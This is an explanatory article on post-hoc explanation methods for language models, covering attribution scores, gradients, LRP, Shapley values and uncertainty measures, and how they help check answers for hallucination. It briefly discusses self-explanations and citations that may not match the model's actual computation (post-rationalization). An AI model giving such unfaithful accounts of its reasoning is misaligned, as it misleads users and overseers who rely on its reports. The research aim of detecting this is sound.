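# Post-hoc explanations of language models and their use in checking answers for uncertainty and fidelity

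## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what can it be used to check?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of what a language model's output depended on, such as certain words in the prompt, a document, or parts of the network. Someone produces it after the model has answered, without changing how the model learned. People use these explanations because large models are too complex to read directly. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, contrast large models with simple ones such as small decision trees, where a person can follow the path from input to output without any further tool.

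Much of the demand for post-hoc explanations comes from hallucination, in which a model makes statements that are false or that the supplied source does not support. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, note that early language models' errors were easy to spot because the text was so often nonsense, whereas a modern model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. A tool that could show where a sentence came from might also show which sentences to doubt.

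The example used throughout is invented. Someone gives a model this document: "Workers began building the Arlen Bridge in 1928. Trains first crossed it in 1931." They then ask when trains first crossed the bridge, and the model answers, "Trains first crossed the Arlen Bridge in 1928."

### How the wrong date comes about

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. After writing "Trains first crossed the Arlen Bridge in", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and the likely ones are "1928" and "1931". (Many models would split a year into two tokens, but this example treats each year as one.)

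Nearly all current models do this with a transformer, a stack of layers that all work on the same set of vectors. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer then makes two kinds of change. Its attention heads look back from the current position over the earlier ones, give each a weight, and bring over a weighted mixture of what they find there. Its feed-forward network (FFN) works on one position at a time, and researchers often describe it as holding learned knowledge. Both add their results to a running vector at each position, the residual stream:

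$$h_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{start}} + \text{(everything the attention heads and FFNs added)}$$

At the end the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score per vocabulary token. That position matters most to anyone explaining the answer, because it is the only one from which attention can reach the whole input. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

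$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the logit for "1928" is 12, the logit for "1931" is 11, and the logits for all other tokens are low enough to ignore, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Logits of 2 and 1 would give the same result, since only the difference between the logits matters. A model that always takes the most likely token writes "1928", while one that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities writes "1931" about one time in four.

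The logit for "1928" could have become the highest in at least two ways, and the reader would see the same text in either case. An attention head may have copied the date from the sentence about building work. Or the FFNs may have raised the logit because of an association learned in training, with little influence from the document.

### Four things an explanation can return

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts interpretability methods by how they treat the model, from behavioural methods, which use only inputs and outputs, to mechanistic methods, which are meant to reverse-engineer the circuits inside. For someone checking an answer, it is more useful to sort the methods by what they return.

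Some tools score each input word by how much it contributed to a chosen output quantity, such as the logit of "1928". This set of scores is called an attribution. The simplest way to get one is ablation, which means blanking a word, running the model again and recording how far the logit falls. Tools such as LIME and SHAP are more elaborate versions of the same idea. On the bridge question, the token "1928" might get most of the score and "building" a little.

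Other tools score whole passages, which is called context attribution. When a system has put twenty retrieved documents into the prompt, the user mostly wants to know which document mattered. A context attribution tool would give the building sentence a high score and the trains sentence a low one.

With access to the model's internals, a researcher can produce a trace of components. For example, the trace might include an attention head in a particular layer that moved "1928" to the last position, and later components that strengthened it. An attribution graph shows such a trace as a network of tokens and internal features, with edges showing the estimated strength of one's influence on another.

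One can also ask the model why it said 1928. Its reply, perhaps "I took the date from the sentence about the first trains," is a self-explanation. Self-explanations are the easiest kind to read, but the model generates them token by token, like any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the reply matches the computation behind the original answer.

All four are produced outside the computation they describe, or at least after it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "fidelity gap" between post-hoc explanations and what the model computes. LIME, for instance, fits a simple substitute model around a single input and explains the substitute. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, can find information there that the model never uses. Direct interventions on internal components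 are more faithful, but their results are so fine-grained that researchers struggle to combine them into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

The alternative is to build a model that uses its explanation to compute its answer. Gao and colleagues propose testing whether the interpretable parts lie on the path to the answer, so that changing them changes the output. A concept bottleneck model passes this test because it first predicts a set of concepts that humans have named, then computes its answer from those concepts alone. To answer the bridge question, such a model would first have to fill in a slot labeled "date of first train", and a user could read what it had filled in. However, the answer loses any information that the chosen concepts leave out, which often reduces accuracy. Gao and colleagues think newer designs are narrowing the accuracy gap with conventional models. Someone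 checking an answer from an existing conventional model still has only post-hoc tools.

### Faithful, plausible, grounded, correct

Four properties of explanations and answers are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. An answer is grounded to the degree that the supplied source supports it, and correct if it is true. Most combinations are possible, as some versions of the bridge case show if we assume that the document's dates are correct.

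| Answer | What the model did | Explanation offered | Answer correct and grounded? | Explanation faithful? | Explanation plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Copied the date from the trains sentence | "From the trains sentence" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1931 | Produced the date from training, ignoring the document | "From the trains sentence" | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1928 | Copied the date from the building sentence | "From the building sentence" | No | Yes | Yes |
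| 1928 | Copied the date from the building sentence | "From the trains sentence" | No | No | Until someone rereads the sentence |
| 1931 | Copied the date from the trains sentence by way of the full stop after it | A high score on a full stop | Yes | Yes | No |

The case in which the model ignores the document is hard to detect because the output looks correct. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have used the document, or it may have already had the answer and found a document to match, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which one happened. Post-rationalization does harm on later questions where the document contradicts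 the model's training and the user expects the answer to follow the document.

Wrong answers with faithful explanations do occur in practice. *RFEval* (2026) tested the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which is related to post-hoc explanation but not the same thing. It planted faulty reasoning and checked whether the answer followed it. A model that followed it faithfully got the answer wrong. Across combinations of model and task, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero once the analysis accounted for differences between models and between tasks. In that setting at least, high accuracy was not evidence that the stated reasoning determined the answer.

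Grounding and correctness share a column in the table because they agree in all five cases, but they can differ. If the document had misprinted the year as 1913, the answer "1913" would be grounded but false. If the model had added that the bridge is made of steel, which it is, the addition would be true but ungrounded. Alansari and Luqman call a statement that contradicts the source an intrinsic hallucination and one that goes beyond it an extrinsic hallucination, and they stress that extrinsic hallucinations may well be accurate. The answer "1928" is an intrinsic hallucination and is also false.

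Papers use "faithfulness" for several of these things. Alansari and Luqman use "faithfulness hallucination" for output that departs from its input or from the user's instructions, which is largely a failure of grounding. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Here the word always refers to the match between an explanation and a computation.

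### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how to score a detector

An explanation is one possible warning sign that an answer is bad. The obvious rival is the model's own uncertainty, which is cheaper to obtain wherever the probabilities are available. The usual measure is predictive entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For the two dates, with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the entropy is $0.33 + 0.51 = 0.84$ bits. An even split would give 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A split of 0.99 to 0.01 would give only 0.08 bits, but the answer would still be wrong if "1928" had the 0.99 probability. Gumaan (2025) points out in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* that a model can give a guess a high probability because of patterns it has learned, without any certainty about the underlying fact.

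Entropy also mixes two kinds of uncertainty that call for different remedies. If the user had asked how old the bridge is, the answer would depend on whether one counts from 1928 or 1931, and the question doesn't specify which. This is input-induced (aleatoric) uncertainty, and it goes away if the user clarifies. If the user had instead asked when the first trains crossed, but supplied no document, and the model's training data contained little about the bridge, the result would be model (epistemic) uncertainty, which calls for more information about the bridge.

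Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the standard formula for separating the two. It imagines many versions of the model, with different parameters $\theta$, all reasonable given the training data:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + \mathbb{I}[y; \theta \mid x]$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about answer $y$ to input $x$. The expectation term is the average entropy of the individual versions, and it represents input-induced uncertainty. The mutual information term $\mathbb{I}$ measures how much the versions disagree, and it represents model uncertainty. In an example with two versions, each splits its probability evenly between the two readings of the question about age. The total is 1 bit, all of it from the entropy within each version. On the question without a document, one version assigns probability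 1 to 1928 and the other assigns probability 1 to 1931. Their average also has an entropy of 1 bit, but each version has zero entropy by itself, so the whole bit comes from disagreement.

In practice nobody has the full range of versions of a large model, and researchers have to approximate it. Liang and colleagues also report a running dispute over whether the classical split suits language models at all. For one thing, "aleatoric" traditionally means irreducible, yet a clarifying question reduces it easily. (The two can be squared: a clarification changes $x$, and the formula holds $x$ fixed.)

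Researchers usually grade a warning sign, whether entropy or something drawn from an explanation, by its AUROC. This is the chance that a detector using that sign scores a randomly chosen bad answer above a randomly chosen good one. Suppose a detector gives two bad answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three good answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC does not mean that a score of 0.9 is a 90 per cent chance of error.

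AUROC also depends on what the researchers counted as "bad". Of the 159 papers on uncertainty that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 tested whether a score predicts correctness and only 11 tested whether it predicts grounding. A detector that performs well on false answers may therefore never have been tested on unsupported ones.

### Who can run the tools

White-box access means having the model's weights and internal activations, while black-box access means having only its output text. Some services fall in between and also return token probabilities, which are enough to compute entropy but not to trace the model's internal computations.

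Users of closed commercial models are usually near the black-box end. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that proprietary interfaces don't expose the gradients or attention weights that many attribution methods need, so outsiders have to alter the input and observe the output instead. Token probabilities are also hard to get. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the developer guide for its current model family, lists the settings that request them as unsupported. In 2025, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* described an interface that ignored such requests and always left the corresponding field empty. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, by contrast, shows developers how to retrieve log probabilities for the chosen token and up to 20 alternatives at each step, but a user's forum post, *Missing logprobs support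 in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none.

Outside researchers can test tools that examine a model's internals only on models with downloadable weights, and the results may not hold for the closed model someone is using.

### Two inferences

If a tool gives the building sentence a high score, a person might conclude that the model took its date from there. That inference from the explanation to the model's computation depends on whether the explanation is faithful. One can begin to test it by deleting the sentence and seeing whether the model still answers "1928".

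Or the person might conclude that the answer is suspect, since a sentence about building work is an odd source for the date of the first train. This inference, about whether the answer deserves trust, needs different evidence that answers with this sort of explanation are wrong or unsupported more often than others. Neither inference guarantees the other. A score that misdescribes the computation could still help detect bad answers if it is higher on them. And a perfectly faithful trace might not help a reader tell whether 1928 or 1931 is correct if they have no document to compare it with.

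## How do attribution methods score the input?

Many attribution methods are additive, which means that the scores they give to the parts of a prompt should sum to a fixed total:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $f(x)$ is the number to explain, such as the logit of "1928", $\phi_i$ is the score of part $i$, and $x'$ is a baseline input that represents the absence of information. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method depends on assumptions about what absence means and how to divide the total. Two methods can therefore give different scores for the same answer without either being wrong.

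### Gradients

Someone with white-box access can measure how sensitive the logit is to each token. For each number in a token's vector, the gradient is the rate at which the logit would change if that number changed slightly. Software computes all the gradients together by running the model forward once and then working backward through the layers, as it does in training. The plain gradient method scores a token by the size of its gradient. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the token's own vector:

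$$R_t = \nabla_{x_t} f \cdot x_t$$

In a linear model, this product is exactly each input's contribution. If $f = 2x_1 + 5x_2$ and the input is (3, 1), the scores are 6 and 5, which sum to the output, 11.

Language models are highly nonlinear, and a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the actual input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input scores zero, even though raising it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. A token's probability also flattens out as it approaches 1, which is one reason to explain the logit instead.

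Gradients in deep networks also tend to be noisy. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, using a grammar task with 29,000 examples. The model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, so the verb's subject should score highly. On the small model Llama-3.2-1B, gradient times input ranked the subject among the top two tokens in 36.5 per cent of cases, compared with 24.1 per cent for random scores.

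### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy for flat regions is to collect gradients all the way from the baseline to the input, along a straight line:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In words, the score is how far the input moved, multiplied by the average gradient on the way.

For $f = x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 3), the path runs through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $3\alpha$ on the path and averages 1.5. Since $x_1$ changes by 2, its score is $1.5 \times 2 = 3$. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, which averages 1, and $x_2$ changes by 3, so its score is $1 \times 3 = 3$. The scores sum to 6, the difference in output between (2, 3) and (0, 0). This property, called completeness,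 holds for any reasonably smooth function.

Gradient times input uses only the gradients at the end of the path, which are 3 and 2. It gives each input a score of 6. Each score correctly measures the effect of setting that input to zero, which would reduce the product from 6 to 0. But the scores add up to 12, twice the output, so they don't divide the output between the inputs.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a number of points. If it takes the gradient at the end of each of $m$ equal steps, each input in the example scores $3(1 + 1/m)$. One step gives 6, which is just gradient times input, while 20 steps give 3.15 and 300 steps give 3.01. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the right total, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise users to check the total and add steps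 if it is off. (This doesn't always work: Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found large errors in a mixture-of-experts model, which switches between subnetworks along the path.)

For a language model, the path starts at a baseline, usually with every token vector set to zero. The software then scales all the vectors up together until they reach their real values. The points in between don't correspond to actual words.

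### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it for image classifiers. Each neuron divides its share of the logit, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. Suppose one input contributed 4 to a neuron and another contributed 2. If the neuron holds a relevance of 3, the inputs receive 2 and 1. For a layer that computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the rule is:

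$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by something close to zero. Because each neuron hands on what it received, the total should be the same in every layer, from the last layer $L$ back to the input tokens:

$$\sum_t R_t^{L} = \dots = \sum_t R_t^{1} = \sum_t R_t^{0} = \text{logit}$$

The conservation rule requires the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer. Real networks deviate from it slightly because the bias $b_j$, a constant that the layer adds whatever its input, absorbs part of the relevance. Arras and colleagues point out that setting all the biases to zero should make the totals match, so programmers can use this to test their code.

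Transformers include steps that the basic rule doesn't cover. An attention head multiplies its attention weights by vectors fetched from earlier positions, and normalisation layers divide each vector by a measure of its spread. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identified these two steps as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers were unreliable. Its version of LRP treats both the attention weights and the divisor as constants, so all the relevance in an attention head goes to the fetched vectors. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so half of it flows back through the attention weights to whatever determined them.

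For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), equal splitting gives each input 3, as does Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline. If $x_1$ is an attention weight and the method treats it as a constant, $x_2$ gets the whole 6. On the bridge question, AttnLRP and the version with constant weights can both credit "1928" for the content that reached the last position, but of the two, only AttnLRP can also credit a word such as "when" for directing the attention head towards a date.

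AttnLRP still needs a rule for softmax, the function that produces the attention weights. For that step alone, Achtibat and colleagues use a rule equivalent to gradient times input. This rule breaks conservation because softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, and those weights can't be attributed to any input.

Arras and colleagues proved that both versions of LRP are equivalent to gradient times input on a slightly altered model, in which the software treats certain quantities as constants when it works backward. This makes them nearly as cheap as a plain gradient. The drawback is that the scores describe a partly simplified model. In the grammar test the simplification often paid off, as the percentage of cases with the subject among the top two tokens shows:

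| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, but on GPT-2 the older LRP beat it, and a related method called ALTI-Logit beat both. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking depended on the model. Their test also assumes that when a model picks the right verb form, it does so by using the subject. That is likely for most sentences, but the test can't confirm it.

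Two objections concern the theory behind LRP. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that LRP can give different scores for two networks that produce identical outputs on every input. This is a flaw if the scores are meant to describe how outputs depend on inputs, but less clearly so if they are meant to describe the computation. Two networks may compute the same output differently, although nothing guarantees that the differences in LRP's scores reflect the differences in computation. More narrowly, *Revisiting LRP* finds that earlier versions of LRP for transformers violate conservation because they ignore positional encoding, the information about each token's position.

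### Attention weights

Attention weights are convenient to use as scores because the model already computes them. A model has many attention heads in many layers, so their weights have to be combined. Common choices are to average the heads in the last layer, to average all heads in all layers, or to use attention rollout, which chains the weights from layer to layer so that a token's score includes influence that passed through other positions.

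Achtibat and colleagues object that scores based on attention weights are not specific to any output. At the last position of the bridge answer, the weights are the same whether the output being explained is "1928" or its rival "1931", because the model computes them before the logits. Attention weights also leave out the FFNs, so they would not show whether an FFN supplied the date from training. Researchers have long argued over whether attention counts as an explanation.

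Gradient-weighted attention fixes the first problem by bringing in the logit. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose a version called Grad-ELLM, which scores token $i$ in each layer as:

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector that attention fetches from token $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the weight on it, and $o$ is the output of the attention step. The gradient measures how much each number $o_c$ in that output affects the logit. Huang and Chan use a smoothed version of the weights, because the actual weights often concentrate on a few tokens. They then combine the scores from several layers. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so within a layer, a token that counted against the answer gets the same score as one that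 had no effect. In the bridge case, this could hide that "1931" counted against the answer.

### Leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME

None of this is possible without access to the model's internals. A user who can only change the prompt and read off a probability can still use ablation. Ablating one word at a time is called leave-one-out, or occlusion:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

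The trouble starts when words depend on each other. Suppose a model rates how positive a phrase is and gives these scores:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −3 |
| "not bad" | +2 |

The phrase "not bad" scores 2. Deleting "not" lowers the score to −3, so leave-one-out gives "not" an attribution of 5. Deleting "bad" lowers the score to −1, so "bad" gets 3. The two attributions sum to 8, although the phrase scores only 2.

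Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. One adds the words one at a time, records how much each changes the score when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. If "not" comes first, it contributes −1, and "bad" then contributes 3, taking the score from −1 to 2. If "bad" comes first, it contributes −3, and "not" then contributes 5. The average is 2 for "not" and 0 for "bad", which sums to 2 as it should. With $d$ parts, where $N$ is the set of all of them and $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present, the formula is:

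$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the chance that exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$ in a random order.

Both sets of scores for "not bad" are right, because they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how much the score would change if one word were removed from this phrase, and without "bad" it would fall by 3. A Shapley value is a word's fair share of the total. The share for "bad" is zero even though the word affects the score, because it lowers the score by 3 on its own and raises it by 3 after "not", and these two effects average to zero.

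Leave-one-out and Shapley values also differ when information is repeated. If a document gives a date twice and the model needs only one mention, deleting either changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Shapley values give each mention half the credit. The zeros are useful for checking whether an answer depends on a single sentence, but misleading about where the answer came from.

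The case for Shapley values rests mostly on axioms. As Sarpong and Commey recount, they are the only scores that always sum to the total, are equal for interchangeable parts, are zero for a part that never makes a difference, and combine linearly when two games are added. Integrated Gradients also rests on axioms but can give different results from the same baseline. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, it gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller value along the path from baseline to input, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

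LIME removes words at random many times and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on samples that are close to the original text. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. In the "not bad" example, suppose that every missing word halves a sample's weight. The best fit then gives 3 to "not" and 1 to "bad". With equal weights the scores would be 2 and 0, the same as the Shapley values, and as the weight on distant samples shrinks towards zero they approach 5 and 3, the leave-one-out scores. So how "close" a sample has to be is more than a technical detail, because it changes what the scores measure. (ContextCite, a tool for tracing answers to their sources, fits a similar linear model to sentences.)

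*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and several other methods share the same additive form. It proposed Shapley values, under the name SHAP, as the standard that these methods approximate. The paper's KernelSHAP method fits a linear model, as LIME does, with weights that make the coefficients exactly equal the Shapley values if one tries every combination of words.

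Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because they require trying every combination of parts, and $d$ parts have $2^d$ combinations. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 parts. The 14-word document about the Arlen Bridge has 16,384 combinations, and a 1,000-token prompt has more than $10^{301}$. People therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of random orders, but each order takes about as many model runs as there are tokens, and halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

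### Methods for text generators

Deleting words from a prompt produces broken text, so a model's output may change because the text is broken rather than because information is missing. Two newer methods try to make gentler changes to the prompt.

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, replace words with plausible alternatives. Their method starts with random scores and repeats the following steps:

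1. Pick 30 per cent of the tokens at random.
2. Replace them with words proposed by RoBERTa, a small model that learned to fill gaps in text.
3. Measure how far the probability of the original answer falls.
4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens if the probability fell, and lower the scores of the others.

If the probability of "1928" falls from 0.73 to 0.23, for example, each replaced token gains 1.1 points on a logarithmic scale and each of the others loses 1.1. Some irrelevant words also gain because they were replaced in the same batch, but this should even out over many rounds. The process stops when ReAGent can replace the 70 per cent of tokens with the lowest scores and the answer is still among the model's top three candidates. This took between about 110 and 360 rounds on average with RoBERTa's suggestions, depending on the model, compared with thousands with random words.

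*Noiser* (Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) keeps every token but adds random noise to its vector. For each token, the method searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's answer unchanged. It then takes the smallest of these amounts, adds that much noise to each token in turn, and scores the token by how much the answer's probability falls. Using the same amount of noise for all tokens makes their scores comparable, and keeping that amount small is supposed to avoid inputs unlike anything in the model's training. Unlike ReAGent, Noiser needs access to the token vectors.

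ReAGent and Noiser both did well in their own evaluations. ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons with seven other methods, on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Noiser had a better average than nine other methods, which did not include ReAGent, on all three of its tasks, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. Plain leave-one-out came second on two of those tasks, ahead of Integrated Gradients and LIME. However, both evaluations used a pair of measures that blank tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the tokens' scores. Huang and Chan show that these measures can favour a method just because its scores are larger on average.

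Cost and access often decide which method is practical. For a prompt of $n$ tokens and a single output token, the requirements are roughly:

| Method | Computation | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | One forward run | Internal activations |
| Gradient, gradient times input, LRP | One forward and one backward run | Weights |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward runs, sometimes more | Weights |
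| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ forward runs | Probability of the answer |
| LIME, sampled Shapley values | One forward run per sample, often hundreds or more | Probability of the answer |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ forward runs | Probability of the answer |
| ReAGent | Hundreds of forward runs, plus RoBERTa | Probability of the answer |
| Noiser | About 10 forward runs per token to find the noise level, then more to score | Token vectors and probabilities |

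If a service doesn't return probabilities, even leave-one-out requires a workaround, such as asking the same question many times and counting how often the model answers "1928".

### Choosing a baseline and a unit

Every score depends on a choice of what the prompt would be without the part being scored. In the product example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients scores from 3 and 3 to 0 and 6. The input and the model are the same, but $x_1$ now equals its baseline value, so none of the change in output is attributed to it.

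For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of zero vectors. No real prompt looks like that, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so a zero vector can represent a word with no importance. They also suggest checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero. A real text that differs from the input in one respect can serve as the baseline instead. If the baseline were the bridge document with "1928" changed to "1931", Integrated Gradients would give every other word a score of exactly zero and attribute the whole difference in output to the date. This would show the effect of changing the date, but not whether "building" mattered. GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, usually drawn from real data, to avoid relying on a single one.

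Methods that remove words require a similar choice about how to represent a missing word. One can delete it, replace it with a neutral token, set its vector to zero or let another model fill the gap. According to Sarpong and Commey, this is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based method. A realistic replacement keeps the text fluent but may restore the missing information. If someone removes "Bridge" from "Arlen Bridge" and RoBERTa puts it back, the word will seem not to matter. Arras and colleagues left Integrated Gradients out of their comparison partly because its baseline affects the results and users can't tune that baseline without a correct answer to compare with.

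The size of the units being scored also matters. Scores for single tokens can show that the model used "1928" and not "1931", but on a long prompt they take a lot of compute and are hard to read. Exact Shapley values take only four model runs when the units are the two sentences of the bridge document. With 20 retrieved documents as units, they take about a million runs, which is possible for a small model but impractical for routine use. Leave-one-out takes 21 runs for the same 20 documents. Removing larger units also leaves text that reads more naturally.

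Adding up the token scores in a sentence can give a different result from scoring the sentence as a whole. The leave-one-out scores for "not" and "bad" sum to 8, but deleting both words changes the output by only 2. Even Shapley values, which always sum to the correct total, can divide that total differently among sentences depending on whether the units scored were tokens or sentences.

### What the toolkits compute

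Most people run these methods through a software library, which sets many of the details for them. Inseq is a library for models that generate text. Zhao and Shan used it for most of the methods they compared, as did Madani and colleagues. The April 2024 version of Inseq's *Attribution Methods* lists the gradient methods, Integrated Gradients, attention weights, leave-one-out and LIME. By default, its leave-one-out blanks one token at a time, and the option to score words the model has already generated is off. If the user doesn't specify which output quantity to explain, Inseq uses a default for the model. Inseq's *Main Functions* describes how to choose another.

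Captum is a more general library for neural networks. Inseq's documentation refers to Captum's implementations of many of these methods. Inseq's gradient methods also replace the model's embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, with a Captum version that makes the vectors accessible. The SHAP library grew out of Lundberg and Lee's paper. According to Sarpong and Commey, KernelSHAP by default fills in absent features from a fixed reference, which treats the features as independent, but words in a sentence depend on one another. Interpreto, another library, has an explicit setting for the size of the input unit, according to its *API* guide.

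For gradient methods, Inseq produces a score for every number in a token's vector. This can mean thousands of scores per token, which must be combined into one. Adding them up preserves the sign and, for Integrated Gradients, the correct total. Treating the scores as a vector and taking its length makes every result positive. On the bridge question, "1931" could then get a high score because it pushed strongly against the answer "1928", and a user looking at a heatmap would mistake that for support.

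## What does a score mean when text is generated token by token?

Researchers developed many attribution methods for classifiers, which read an input and produce one output. A language model produces its output one token at a time, and reads each token back before it chooses the next. If $w_1$ is the first token of the answer, $w_2$ the second and so on, the probability of the whole answer is:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(w_1 \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(w_2 \mid \text{prompt}, w_1) \times P(w_3 \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, w_2) \times \dots$$

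When the model picks the date in "Trains first crossed the Arlen Bridge in 1928", its input therefore contains the document, the question and the seven words it has just written. The last of those words, "in", is part of the answer, but it is probably also an important part of the input, since it makes a year more likely. Someone who asks why the model said 1928 wants to know about the document, so a high score on "in" won't help them. "What explains the answer?" could mean at least three things: what made "1928" likely as the next token, which words of the prompt made it likely given the seven words already there, or which words of the prompt led to the whole sentence.

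### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that a score has no definite meaning until five choices have been made. Nguyen calls the set of choices an Attribution Contract, and their initials spell SCOPE.

| Choice | What one has to decide | Options on the bridge question |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Which number to divide up | The logit, probability or log-probability of "1928" |
| Conditioning | What to hold fixed | Nothing, or the seven words before "1928" |
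| Output | What to explain | "1928" or the whole sentence |
| Process | How the model generates text | Left to right, for nearly all current models |
| Eligible features | Which tokens can receive a score | The prompt alone, or the prompt and the seven words |

The method leaves a fixed token in the input unchanged, never blanking it or moving it towards the baseline. The list includes the process because diffusion language models start from masked text and fill it in over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. In Nguyen's example, the blank after "The capital of France is" first becomes "city" and later "Paris". One can ask in which round the answer became "Paris", a question that doesn't arise for a model that writes each word once.

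To show how much the choices matter, Nguyen takes a model that has translated "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and applies Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input) in three ways:

| Setting | Target | Eligible tokens | Held fixed | Where the score goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | Prompt and "Le chien est" | Nothing | Mostly to "Le chien est" |
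| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | Prompt | "Le chien est" | Mostly to "black" |
| Span-level | The whole French sentence | Prompt | The French sentence | Only to prompt tokens |

All three are reasonable. "Le chien est" makes an adjective likely, and the masculine "chien" favours "noir" over "noire", but "black" determines which adjective is correct. In the span-level setting, the score is the log-probability of the whole sentence, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so "dog" can receive credit for "chien" and "black" for "noir".

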